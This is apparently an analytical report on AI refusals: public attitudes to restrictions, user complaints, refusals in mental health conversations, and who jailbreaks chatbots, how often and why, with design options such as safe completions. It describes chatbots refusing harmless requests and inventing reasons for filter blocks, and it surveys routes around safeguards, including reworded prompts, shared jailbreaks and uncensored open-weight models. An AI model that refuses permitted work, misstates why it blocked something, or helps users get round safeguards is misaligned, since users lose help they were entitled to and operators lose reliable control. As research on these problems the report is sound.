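People who dislike refusals may still want AI companies to restrict their models. In the survey reported in *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), 63.3% of respondents thought AI's ability to generate specific content should be restricted, while 33.9% had misgivings about ChatGPT's willingness to produce content related to hate speech. People may therefore support restrictions in general without worrying about a given kind of content.

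*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) asked people in 13 countries whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI. More than 20% said yes, and in most countries the figure was 30% or more. Their examples included particular people and events, and some worried that AI would misinterpret sacred texts. One person thought AI shouldn't depict people at all. The paper calls this a significant global consensus, which seems too strong for a view held by about a third of respondents. The answers do show that a rule that seems obviously right to one group of users can baffle another.

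Neither result shows whether the public would support a ban on explicit fiction, or whether people think a private company should impose one. The Arena votes are a little more specific. Refusals fared better on illegal acts than on violence. Refusals on sexual content also fared poorly, but there were only 42 of them.

People can want restrictions and still dislike being refused. Survey respondents are judging a rule for everyone, including people they have reason to fear, while users who are refused know why they made the request. A novelist could sincerely support limits on violent content and still be exasperated when a filter applies them to the kidnapper in her novel. A company that cites public support for its restrictions therefore shouldn't expect the same people to accept being refused.

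### What Reddit users complained about

Ratings and votes capture a reaction to one reply. The best evidence so far of what people do afterwards is what they choose to report themselves. Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse" and found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 were about moderation of creative work. They drew their 130 posts at random from those 1,123. People who accepted a refusal and got on with something else had little reason to post, so the sample leans heavily toward complaints.

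Still, users of three of the six tools praised the blocking of clearly harmful material. One user, discussing a blocked request for pornographic images, was "really glad this sort of thing wasn't available in my teens".

The complaints covered more of the tools.

| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Moderation ignored the creative purpose | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
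| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| The explanation was unclear or missing | 5 |
| The published rules were vague | 3 |
| Appeals were slow or ineffective | 3 |

These figures are counts of tools, so they show how widespread a problem is across products but not how many users have it. Most of the complaints are about accuracy and procedure. Only the one about creative purpose is clearly an objection to the rules themselves, and even some of those blocks were probably mistakes by the company's own standards.

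Zheng and colleagues wrote explanations that fit the question, so the experiments missed a problem that people described on Reddit. When these users asked a chatbot why it had blocked something, they got nonsense. One user asked ChatGPT for pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four images. ChatGPT said it didn't know why. Another user pointed out that the model often has no access to the real reason, because a separate filter made the decision, so it makes up one that suits the prompt. A false explanation could do more damage than none, since a user who recognizes it as false has grounds to doubt the next one.

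When users weren't given reliable reasons for refusals, they came up with their own. One suspected that ChatGPT was stricter with friends who were always trying to break it. This is plausible, since Anthropic says it may make its filters more sensitive for repeat offenders. But a user who gets an unexplained block can't tell a deliberate policy from a random error, and some users assumed bias.

### Rewording, jailbreaking and giving up

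Rewording the prompt was often the easiest response, and sometimes the company recommended it. DreamStudio, an image generator, blurs pictures that might be inappropriate. On its help page, the company offered no appeal and told dissatisfied users to try a different prompt. A ChatGPT user described using up much of their message allowance by redoing a message ten times to find out which words had set off the filter.

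Someone who sends ten versions of a blocked message, changing a word at a time, may have a legitimate request but behaves much like someone probing the filter for a weakness. A company that counts such sequences as jailbreak attempts will overestimate how many people are trying to get forbidden material, because its own mistaken refusals cause some of these sequences. The user also learns how the filter works, whatever their intent.

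Some users also discussed jailbreaking as a way around mistaken blocks. We would expect this if people feel little guilt about getting something the rules allow. The posts don't show whether these users later used the same methods for requests the rules forbid, which would be more worrying.

Formal complaints were less attractive. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 companies, and only three mentioned feedback from users who thought content had been wrongly blocked. One Midjourney user with many mistaken blocks knew that it was possible to contact support, "but that takes time and effort every time". Another appealed and got an automated message saying that the AI moderator had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, so an appeals process that takes weeks isn't a practical alternative for a single picture, even if its decisions are fair.

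Others stopped using the tool, or stopped trying certain ideas in case they triggered a warning.

### Refusals in mental health conversations

A refusal can hurt much more when someone is asking for support than when they are asking for a picture. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support.

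In the survey, both groups rated the psychological impact of refusals in scenarios drawn mostly from bad experiences that people had shared online. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals rated the impact 4.07 on average and the users 3.64. Both averages are close to neutral, which is milder than one might expect from the interviews. Across the two groups, people expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49).

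In the interviews, one man said he had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, though he hadn't asked for any. He found the suggestion infantilizing and said that after such a reply the system no longer seemed to be on his side. Someone else, who had used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide, asked it about a prayer, and it replied that it couldn't break curses. Both replies look like mistaken refusals that imply the user is naive rather than malicious.

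The spiritual user switched to Google's Gemini and told Tang and colleagues that it offered less depth than hoped for but at least some guidance. This is the simplest form of displacement. Gemini only had to be a bit more useful than the old model, not unrestricted. Because the switch involved no jailbreak and broke no rule, a provider looking for jailbreak attempts would have missed it.

Two other users eventually accepted being refused. One had been angry and felt he was losing a friend, but later decided ChatGPT had done the right thing by telling him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The other had wanted the chatbot's support in an online argument and felt "kind of betrayed" when it declined. They eventually reasoned that it was just a machine trying to be safe, but added, "I still felt like nobody could help me."

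Both participants came to see the refusal as legitimate, but this comforted only the one who had somewhere else to go. An explanation can make a refusal seem legitimate, but it doesn't give the user a good alternative. A referral to a crisis line was nearly worthless to another participant, who has a disability and worries that crisis lines may send the police.

The timing of feedback also matters. Zheng and colleagues collected ratings within moments, and Arena users vote as soon as they have read the replies. Both methods would have recorded the first man's anger and missed his change of mind. Six interviews are too few to show how common that change is, but a company can't find out if it asks for feedback only right after a refusal.

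The interviews also complicate the case for gentler refusals. One woman said that the first blunt refusal she received made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. Soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere without saying so, felt to her like "camouflage". She liked the approach of Replika, a companion chatbot, which says that it is still learning how to talk about a topic. That wording puts the blame on the system instead of the user, but it isn't honest if the real reason is a policy. Her view is almost the opposite of what participants told Zheng and colleagues about partial compliance, perhaps because she had used chatbots long enough to recognize a soft refusal.

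### From disliking a refusal to getting around it

Nearly all the numbers in these studies measure dislike. Zheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, but did not measure their behavior. Such answers call for caution because, in piracy research, people's attitudes predicted their intentions much better than they predicted later behavior.

Chatbot Arena could have provided better evidence, because its data included about 7,500 conversations that went on past the first reply, and some of these presumably show what people typed after a refusal. Pasch left them out, partly because follow-up messages could involve jailbreaking. That was sensible for a study of satisfaction, but it removed the behavior that a study of circumvention would need. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use votes from the same site,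 now called LMArena, to model both people's taste for risky prompts and their choice between models. This comes closer to measuring displacement. Still, leaving a familiar model means giving up saved conversations and perhaps a subscription, which voting for a rival does not require.

How much users dislike a refusal could easily be a bad predictor of whether they try to get around it. Most people in the coins experiment obeyed a pointless rule that cost them money, so someone can resent a refusal and still comply. A user who hardly minds a refusal may also reword the prompt out of habit.

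The difference could matter most for partial compliance. It had the best ratings of any refusal, but a vague answer that isn't presented as a refusal is likely to prompt a follow-up question. The novelist who gets a scene without the beating may assume that the model misunderstood and ask again, more insistently each time. She might be less annoyed than after a direct refusal but make more attempts to get what she wanted. Zheng and colleagues' participants couldn't ask again, because they rated a reply written in advance and then moved on to the next question.

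## Who jailbreaks, why, and what bans change

In the summer of 2024, about two-thirds of regular chatbot users in Britain who had ever been refused a request said they had tried to get the output anyway. Much of this was probably just asking again. People who jailbreak seriously have such different reasons that no single remedy could work on all of them.

### How common jailbreaking is

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 adults whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the UK population. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users gave usable answers to the main survey. Of the 834 who answered a question about refusals, 351 had been refused at least once. Of these, 231 had tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused, about half of them more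 than once. Those 231 people were 28% of the regular users who answered the question, which suggests that perhaps 9% or 10% of all British adults had tried this at the time.

The question was broad. Grosse and Ebert count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits as jailbreaking, and they asked whether people had ever tried to get something that the chatbot had at first intentionally refused. A novelist who resends a beating scene with a note that it's fiction would truthfully answer yes, as would someone who spent a weekend trying to extract a drug recipe. The 28% is therefore closer to an upper limit on jailbreaking in the strict sense than to an estimate of it.

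Conversation logs don't depend on what people remember or admit. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labeled 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. *WildChat* (2024) describes over a million conversations with ChatGPT, collected through a free, anonymous service. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six collections, including WildChat, into a set of 2.2 million conversations for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*.

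| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Ever trying to get output the chatbot had refused | 28% of regular users |
| *ToxicChat* | Deliberately tricking the chatbot into toxic output | 1.75% of opening messages |
| *WildChat* | Using one of seven jailbreak prompts that circulated online | Under 1% of conversations |
| Creo and colleagues | Any conversation in which software rated the user's side as toxic | 5% of conversations |

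The survey counts people and the logs count messages or conversations, so the results don't conflict. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations a year, and 280 of them try a jailbreak in three of theirs. Then 840 of the 100,000 conversations, or 0.84%, include an attempt, even though 28% of the people have tried.

All three log measures capture jailbreaking imperfectly. The figure from Creo and colleagues is the loosest because they deliberately ignored what users intended, so it includes people who swear at the chatbot and misses people who trick it in polite language. The WildChat figure is a minimum because it counts only the seven best-known jailbreak prompts. The human labels in ToxicChat come closest to the ordinary meaning of "jailbreak", but they cover only the first message. A person who asks honestly, gets a refusal and then tries a trick would appear as someone with a harmless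 question. That sequence is the most important one to record for finding out whether refusals cause jailbreaking.

The logs are also old, and the people in them were unusual. The WildChat paper warns that an anonymous service may attract people who want to discuss things they would avoid under their own names, and that links to the service circulated on Reddit. It seems safe to say that a large minority of regular users have tried to get past a refusal and that a small percentage of conversations involve a real jailbreak. Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether jailbreaking has become more common since the logs were collected.

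A few people account for a lot of the activity. The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times in WildChat, but at most about 1,300 people used them. One prompt appeared 3,903 times but had only 211 users, who used it an average of about 18 times each. In the British survey, about 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried to get around a refusal, and people who rated themselves as knowing more about chatbots had tried more often. Neither gender nor self-rated knowledge predicted jailbreaking in a regression that included several traits, so there isn't a reliable profile of the typical jailbreaker.

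### The first people to share jailbreaks

The best evidence on motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models by hand. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers began with the people who posted most about these attacks online, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to talk.

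Inie and colleagues don't give exact counts, but they use "most" for more than half of the 28 participants, "many" for seven to 13, and "some" for four to six. Most participants jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. People who do it for fun don't much mind whether the attempt succeeds. One participant tried to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. The model instead wrote a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, and the participant thought this was better than the fight.

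Curiosity was just as important. One participant described wondering whether a model would do something and then getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Many were also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not control the company's models, because a clever opponent could break them at once. Some did it because they tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to. Many mentioned the social credit they got for a good post, and one had reached 100,000 people by having ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

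None of the participants expressed any wish to do harm, but this is a weak finding. Inie and colleagues write that participants were not malicious "according to themselves", and admit that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The study also covered only people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and its definition of the activity excludes malice, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of all jailbreakers are harmless.

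Good intentions didn't always prevent harm. One participant noticed that a website for generating illustrated children's stories was vulnerable and explained the weakness to someone else. That person tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of people with their heads cut off.

The interviews took place when the technology was new and the whole scene consisted, by one participant's estimate, of about a dozen active people on Twitter. The novelty hadn't entirely worn off by mid-2024. Of the 231 people in the British survey who had tried to get past a refusal, 129 said they were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Over a hundred gave more than one of these reasons. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name than jailbreaking for most of what they found.

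### Five reasons to get around a refusal

These motives are too broad to help a company decide what to change. "Wanted specific information" could describe a nurse with a legitimate question or a poisoner. Sorting people by their objection to the refusal, if they have one, is more useful.

| Reason | Should greater legitimacy reduce demand? |
|---|---|
| The refusal was a mistake | Yes, if the company applies its rule correctly |
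| The user disagrees with the rule | Yes, if the company changes the rule or persuades the user |
| Sport | Very little |
| Research | No, and it might increase it |
| Intent to harm | No |

The right-hand column contains predictions. The evidence for each row is indirect because no experiment has yet tested whether making a restriction seem more legitimate changes the number of jailbreak attempts.

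Two people in the British survey wrote in their own reasons, and both fit a mistaken refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene. The other knew that the chatbot had misread the request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong." Two out of 231 is probably an undercount, because Grosse and Ebert offered only three motives to choose from, and none of them was that the refusal was wrong. Most people in that position would presumably have ticked "specific information." The Reddit threads that Gao and colleagues collected also include people who jailbroke to get harmless material. The prediction is strongest for this group.

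People who try to get around a restriction probably often disagree with it, at least when it covers sexual content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of the user messages in *WildChat*, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual. This suggests that people weren't mostly seeking instructions for weapons. But the topic of a request doesn't reveal why someone made it. Someone who asks for an explicit story may think the restriction is absurd, or may think it reasonable and want the story anyway. A better rule, or a better argument for the current one, would sway only the first person.

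Several of the participants Inie and colleagues interviewed questioned whether offensive language deserved so much attention. One didn't think anybody should care if an AI says racist things, since people will be racist or not regardless. The dangers participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that rely on text. So even enthusiastic jailbreakers don't treat all rules alike, and a company that frustrates its users by restricting rude jokes may make them less willing to accept rules that matter more, though no one has tested this.

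Fun is the best-documented motive for jailbreaking. The founder of Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, told Fortune (2023) that getting a refused prompt answered felt like a video game, "like you just unlocked that next level". This motive is also the hardest to do anything about, because people who enjoy getting around restrictions don't want them removed.

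Some people who look like players may instead be showing reactance, the urge to do something because it is forbidden. The jailbreaker known as Pliny has said in an interview that being told no spurs him on. Someone like that should lose interest in the output once the restriction is lifted, whereas a player would look for another restriction. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, since a refusal is both an insult and a puzzle, and one famous jailbreaker's account of himself is weak evidence about the thousands who copy other people's prompts. The distinction still matters for how a refusal is worded, because a curt or moralizing one could provoke someone who hates being told no but wouldn't bother a player.

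Researchers and worried amateurs test a restriction because they think it ought to hold. If a company convinced more people that its rule against helping with cyberattacks was vital, more of them might check whether it worked. At two hacker conventions, a group called AI Village had attendees attack models, and the resulting conversations are among the collections that Creo and colleagues combined. Creo and colleagues read a sample from these events and from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. In most of it, people were asking general questions and testing what the systems could do, probably as preparation, rather than jailbreaking. A company that treats every probing message as a sign of discontent will misjudge this group, and it has no reason to want fewer such testers as long as they report what they find.

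Researchers know much less about people who intend harm, because they don't volunteer for interviews. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, which lack working safeguards. Experienced users there gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These people's goals don't depend on how the AI company behaves.

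But the total of 32 is an unreliable guide to how many jailbreakers are dangerous, because it counts listings rather than people and the study defines crime broadly. Lin, Li and colleagues include sexual role-play and erotic storytelling among their four "cybercriminal activities", alongside hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play they found involved children, which is a serious crime. Much of the rest may have come from adults writing erotica, who belong with the people who disagree with the rule.

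One person can also belong to several groups, for instance by trying a jailbreak after a mistaken refusal and then continuing for fun. The proportions are unknown and surely differ between restrictions. I would guess that mistaken refusals account for most attempts to get around limits on fictional violence, and that fun is a common motive when a restriction is notorious.

### What a stronger filter changes

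Filters make jailbreaks less likely to succeed whatever the user's motive, so the same result takes more effort. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*. At five minutes an attempt, a user needs ten minutes on average when *p* = 0.5 and 100 minutes when *p* = 0.05. A novelist mildly annoyed by a refusal would give up long before that, but the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed, who didn't mind spending an afternoon on a jailbreak, would keep trying.

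Most people who jailbreak don't write their own prompts, however. Many of the jailbreaks in *WildChat* were exact copies of prompts that circulated online, so hundreds of people could reuse what one person had written. Because companies keep updating their models, a shared prompt may soon stop working. A good defense therefore mainly makes it harder for people who copy prompts to find one that still works.

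After OpenAI updated its models on June 27, 2023, toxic ChatGPT replies in the WildChat logs fell sharply and mostly stayed down. According to Creo and colleagues, users' messages remained about as toxic as before. Taken at face value, this suggests that the update reduced how often people succeeded but not how often they tried. That is a little surprising, because the simple decision model described earlier predicts that some people stop trying when their chance of success falls.

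The finding is less certain than it looks. Creo and colleagues measure change on a scale from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. Toxic replies changed by −0.22 and users' messages by an average of −0.04. But individual comparisons varied around the average for users' messages with a standard deviation of 0.18, so in some months those messages may have changed almost as much as the replies did. Because the service was open to anyone, discouraged users could also have left while new ones arrived, and the average would not show either change. Toxic messages are also only a rough sign of attempts to get around a refusal.

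Creo and colleagues also conclude that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations, and that people seem to have reached a limit in complexity rather than being in an arms race with the companies. Their definition weakens this conclusion because it counts any conversation with a toxic message as a jailbreak. The result may show only that people write sexual or insulting messages as simply as they write other ones.

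### Closing forums and accounts

On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, as PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that day. The ban took members by surprise. A blog post titled *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes it to Reddit's site-wide rule against breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The rule doesn't obviously apply to a forum about other companies' chatbots, and the blogger saw the ban as "a power move designed to discourage resistance". One angry blog post doesn't establish how the forum's users as a whole felt, but it shows how a ban can confirm what some users already believe about the companies that make the rules.

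X, formerly Twitter, made jailbreaking punishable in its January 2026 terms. All 14 AI companies whose policies Gao and colleagues reviewed already prohibited jailbreaking, so X's ban was not much of a departure.

No one seems to have published counts of jailbreak attempts before and after either change. The forum's membership of 229,000 is a poor measure of attempts, because joining takes one click and many members presumably only read. Still, how the community works gives some idea of what a ban could do.

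Jailbreakers have never gathered in one place. Those Inie and colleagues interviewed used Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across several platforms, found that 42.9% of those it collected appeared first on Discord, a chat service with many semi-private groups. If new jailbreaks mostly start in such groups and reach Reddit later, closing a Reddit forum would make existing jailbreaks harder to find but do little to stop people from developing new ones. It would mainly affect casual users such as the novelist, who might have found the forum through a search engine, much as takedown notices mainly affected casual pirates.

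A ban could also make jailbreaking seem less normal, which might matter given how much expecting others' disapproval affected obedience in the coins experiment. Jailbreakers seldom met disapproval from one another. Only one of the 28 participants mentioned negative feedback about their posts, and it had happened once. But those who follow the hobby into a private group will still hear only from enthusiasts.

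Companies also have a harder time fixing gaps in their restrictions when jailbreak forums move out of public view. When jailbreaks first spread, a few prolific posters ran public collections of them, and Inie and colleagues point out that model developers used these to find and close gaps. Where a restriction guards against serious danger, losing warning of new jailbreaks could matter more than keeping novices from learning them.

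Account bans target the user directly, but Anthropic's published total doesn't show how many of the banned users had been jailbreaking. To tell whether bans reduce demand for jailbreaks, researchers would also need to know how many of those users came back under another name and how many switched to a different model. Attempts on Claude could fall because users gave up or because they moved to another model.

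Switching to another service is a familiar option among people who use chatbots for fiction and role-play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about the companion service Character.AI, has a category for posts about why people joined or left, which platforms they moved to, and the migration tools the community built. A fair number of users probably wanted to leave, since people don't usually build such tools otherwise, but restrictions are only one possible reason.

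### Models that don't refuse

The most complete way around AI restrictions is to use an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. The number of new apps using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

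The timing of that rise suggests it had more to do with convenience than with opposition to restrictions. The growth in apps began when it became easier to install and run existing models. Months later, in late 2025, a new tool automated the removal of refusals, and the output of altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs concludes that the number of apps depends more on convenience than on how many uncensored models there are. Software built on AI was also spreading quickly during those months, so part of the rise may have had nothing to do with refusals.

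Convenience matters because almost all the effort of using an open model comes at the start. Suppose setup takes 240 minutes and later requests take no extra effort. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes per request, the open model saves time only after 24 requests. If a stronger filter raises that to 100 minutes, the open model saves time by the third request. Stronger filters should therefore push the heaviest users toward open models first, while occasional users give up or rephrase. As setup gets easier, switching saves time after fewer requests for everyone.

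Some people use uncensored models through ready-made apps. Lin, Li and colleagues found one that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Unlike most pirates, who take the unauthorized version because it's free, these customers pay for an unrestricted chatbot, which suggests that price didn't drive them away from mainstream ones.

How people use these models is only partly clear. Of the 1,643 apps that 10a Labs identified, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The researchers classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning their functions could serve honest or harmful purposes. Document processing doesn't seem to require an uncensored model, so those developers may have wanted to avoid refusals on ordinary files or may have just picked a model that was easy to install.

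Download counts are a worse guide to how many people want to get around restrictions. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models and found that 25 had each passed a million downloads. The most downloaded, at over 19 million, was Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation. Developers had plenty of other reasons to download it, so treating its downloads as a measure of that demand would be a serious mistake.

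Removing the models is harder than banning a forum. On average, other people had repackaged each altered model 2.4 times, often on separate accounts and sites, so deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. 10a Labs stresses this persistence, but it also found that just three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests a weak point. One of those accounts, responsible for 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Losing all three would not stop determined users, but it would inconvenience people who rely on the first result they find.

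How much a user gives up by switching depends on what they want. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. This applies to the largest open models, which few people can run at home. The altered models that 10a Labs counted were mostly much smaller, and 41% were in a size range suited to laptops and consumer graphics cards.

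A small model may already be good enough to write the novelist's sex scene, so a company that refuses can't stop her from getting it elsewhere. Advanced help with biology or hacking is different, since the closed model may be the only one capable of giving it. In that case, the company's refusal still keeps the help out of reach, at least until an open model catches up.

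## How to design restrictions that fewer people want to get around

A company can't stop a novelist from using a small open-weight model to write a sex scene, but it can give her less reason to look for another model. It can do this in at least six ways, including narrowing the rule and hearing her appeal. The evidence is about satisfaction, complaints and switching, so the case that each change would reduce attempts to get around restrictions depends partly on inference.

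### Narrowing the rule to the harm

The fewer harmless requests a rule covers, the fewer people have a reason to resent it. Human rights law offers a test for rules that cover too much, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, applied it to the policies of six chatbots. The test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty:

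- Legality: is the rule clear and specific enough for people to know what it forbids?
- Legitimacy: does it protect an interest that the treaty recognizes, such as other people's rights or reputations?
- Necessity: does it restrict no more than that interest requires?

Legitimacy in this test concerns a rule's purpose, whereas perceived legitimacy concerns what users believe. As Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept, the treaty doesn't bind companies, but a company can still ask itself the three questions.

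They judged that the policies they collected in January 2024 failed all three parts. No company clearly defined misinformation or explained what harm it might do, and none specified exactly which groups its hate speech rule protected. The hate speech rules also seemed stricter than those of social media platforms, even though a chatbot's reply goes only to the person who asked.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked chatbots for the main arguments behind controversial statements, such as that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, and for Facebook posts on both sides. The chatbots refused more than 40% of these prompts and often wrote posts for only one side. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and the chatbots they tested are long out of date.

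The test is still useful for the novelist's sex scene. OpenAI's rule is fairly specific, and keeping explicit material away from children is a purpose the treaty would accept. But if the company can tell adults from children, a ban that also covers adults goes further than that purpose requires. A ban on helping people make dangerous pathogens passes all three parts. A rule that mainly protects the company's image fails the second, because the treaty allows restrictions to protect other people's reputations, not the company's own.

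Necessity is much harder to judge in biology, where the same work can help or harm people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, which researchers can't develop without growing the pathogen they want to stop. Anthropic narrowed its biology rule in August 2026, and a September update reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

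The same article has one of the few pieces of evidence for displacement, where broad rules drive people away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. However, Perla's business benefits when customers want more than one model, and there are no figures on whether his users came back in September.

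A rule can also be too narrow. For years Anthropic blocked only a small set of questions about biological weapons, roughly in line with the necessity test. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. Its newest models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein software could. So a rule that bothered hardly anyone may have become too weak, and users' complaints would never have revealed it, because the people a rule protects usually don't know it exists. Complaints can help a company find requests it blocks needlessly, but to decide where the boundary should be, it has to test what its models can do.

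### Answering in part

A company can also keep a restriction as it is and change the response people get when they reach it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025, using a training method called safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

Developers trained earlier models to judge each request and then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one. This gives both honest and dishonest users a reason to reword requests that the model refuses.

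With safe completions, the model evaluates its own answer instead. It learns to give a full answer to a harmless question, general guidance without usable details when a subject is restricted, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives when no part of the request is safe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match, and the test is now whether a reply would make harm materially easier to cause. Someone who asks how car thieves operate can therefore get a broad overview of common methods. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building still gets a refusal, even if the information requested is general.

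During training, the model earns a reward for each reply:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering good alternatives and explaining a refusal clearly. The values below are made up to show how the formula works.

| Reply to a risky question | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 |
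| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with one minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. If it added them, the dangerous answer would score 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, so the model would learn almost no preference for the refusal.

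OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
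| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. They show a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

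Yuan and colleagues did not measure circumvention, and the gains in helpfulness they report are weaker evidence about it than they appear. In a separate test with automated grading, the smaller model's helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But that scale gives a flat refusal 1 and general safety advice 2, even if the advice doesn't help with the user's stated task. A model could therefore gain a whole point by adding advice that the user didn't want and that wouldn't change their mind about trying a jailbreak.

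There are better reasons to expect some effect. People in the partial-compliance experiment were much more satisfied with a partial answer than with any refusal. Those partial answers hid what they left out. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5 instead states what it won't provide, then offers a checklist of questions for suppliers. A user who gets that reply is less likely to think the model misunderstood and ask again. Rewording should also work less often when the model judges its answer rather than the user's apparent intent, so fewer people will learn that it works.

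Where even a general answer would reveal too much, a company can keep the refusal and improve the rest of the response. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

Partial answers are dangerous mainly because they can add up. Suppose a company allows any answer that takes someone at most a tenth of the way to a dangerous result. Ten such answers on different parts of the problem could take them all the way, even though each one was allowed. To detect this, a company has to look at requests together. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This reduces every customer's privacy, and it can't detect someone who gets half of the answers from another provider.

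A model that answers more also has more chances to give harmful information. Yuan and colleagues found that the smaller model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though they think the extra failures were mostly minor. That risk is probably acceptable for a question about car theft, but a company might reasonably prefer a complete refusal for questions about pathogens, at least for the most dangerous steps.

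### Publishing rules and reasons

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates its rules with examples of good and bad replies.

These documents could make a restriction seem more legitimate because readers can check whether a refusal followed the rule and can dispute the stated reason instead of guessing at it. But few users will read them before making a request. Even some users Twitter had just penalized didn't know it had rules. A published reason will affect most people only if it also appears in the refusal.

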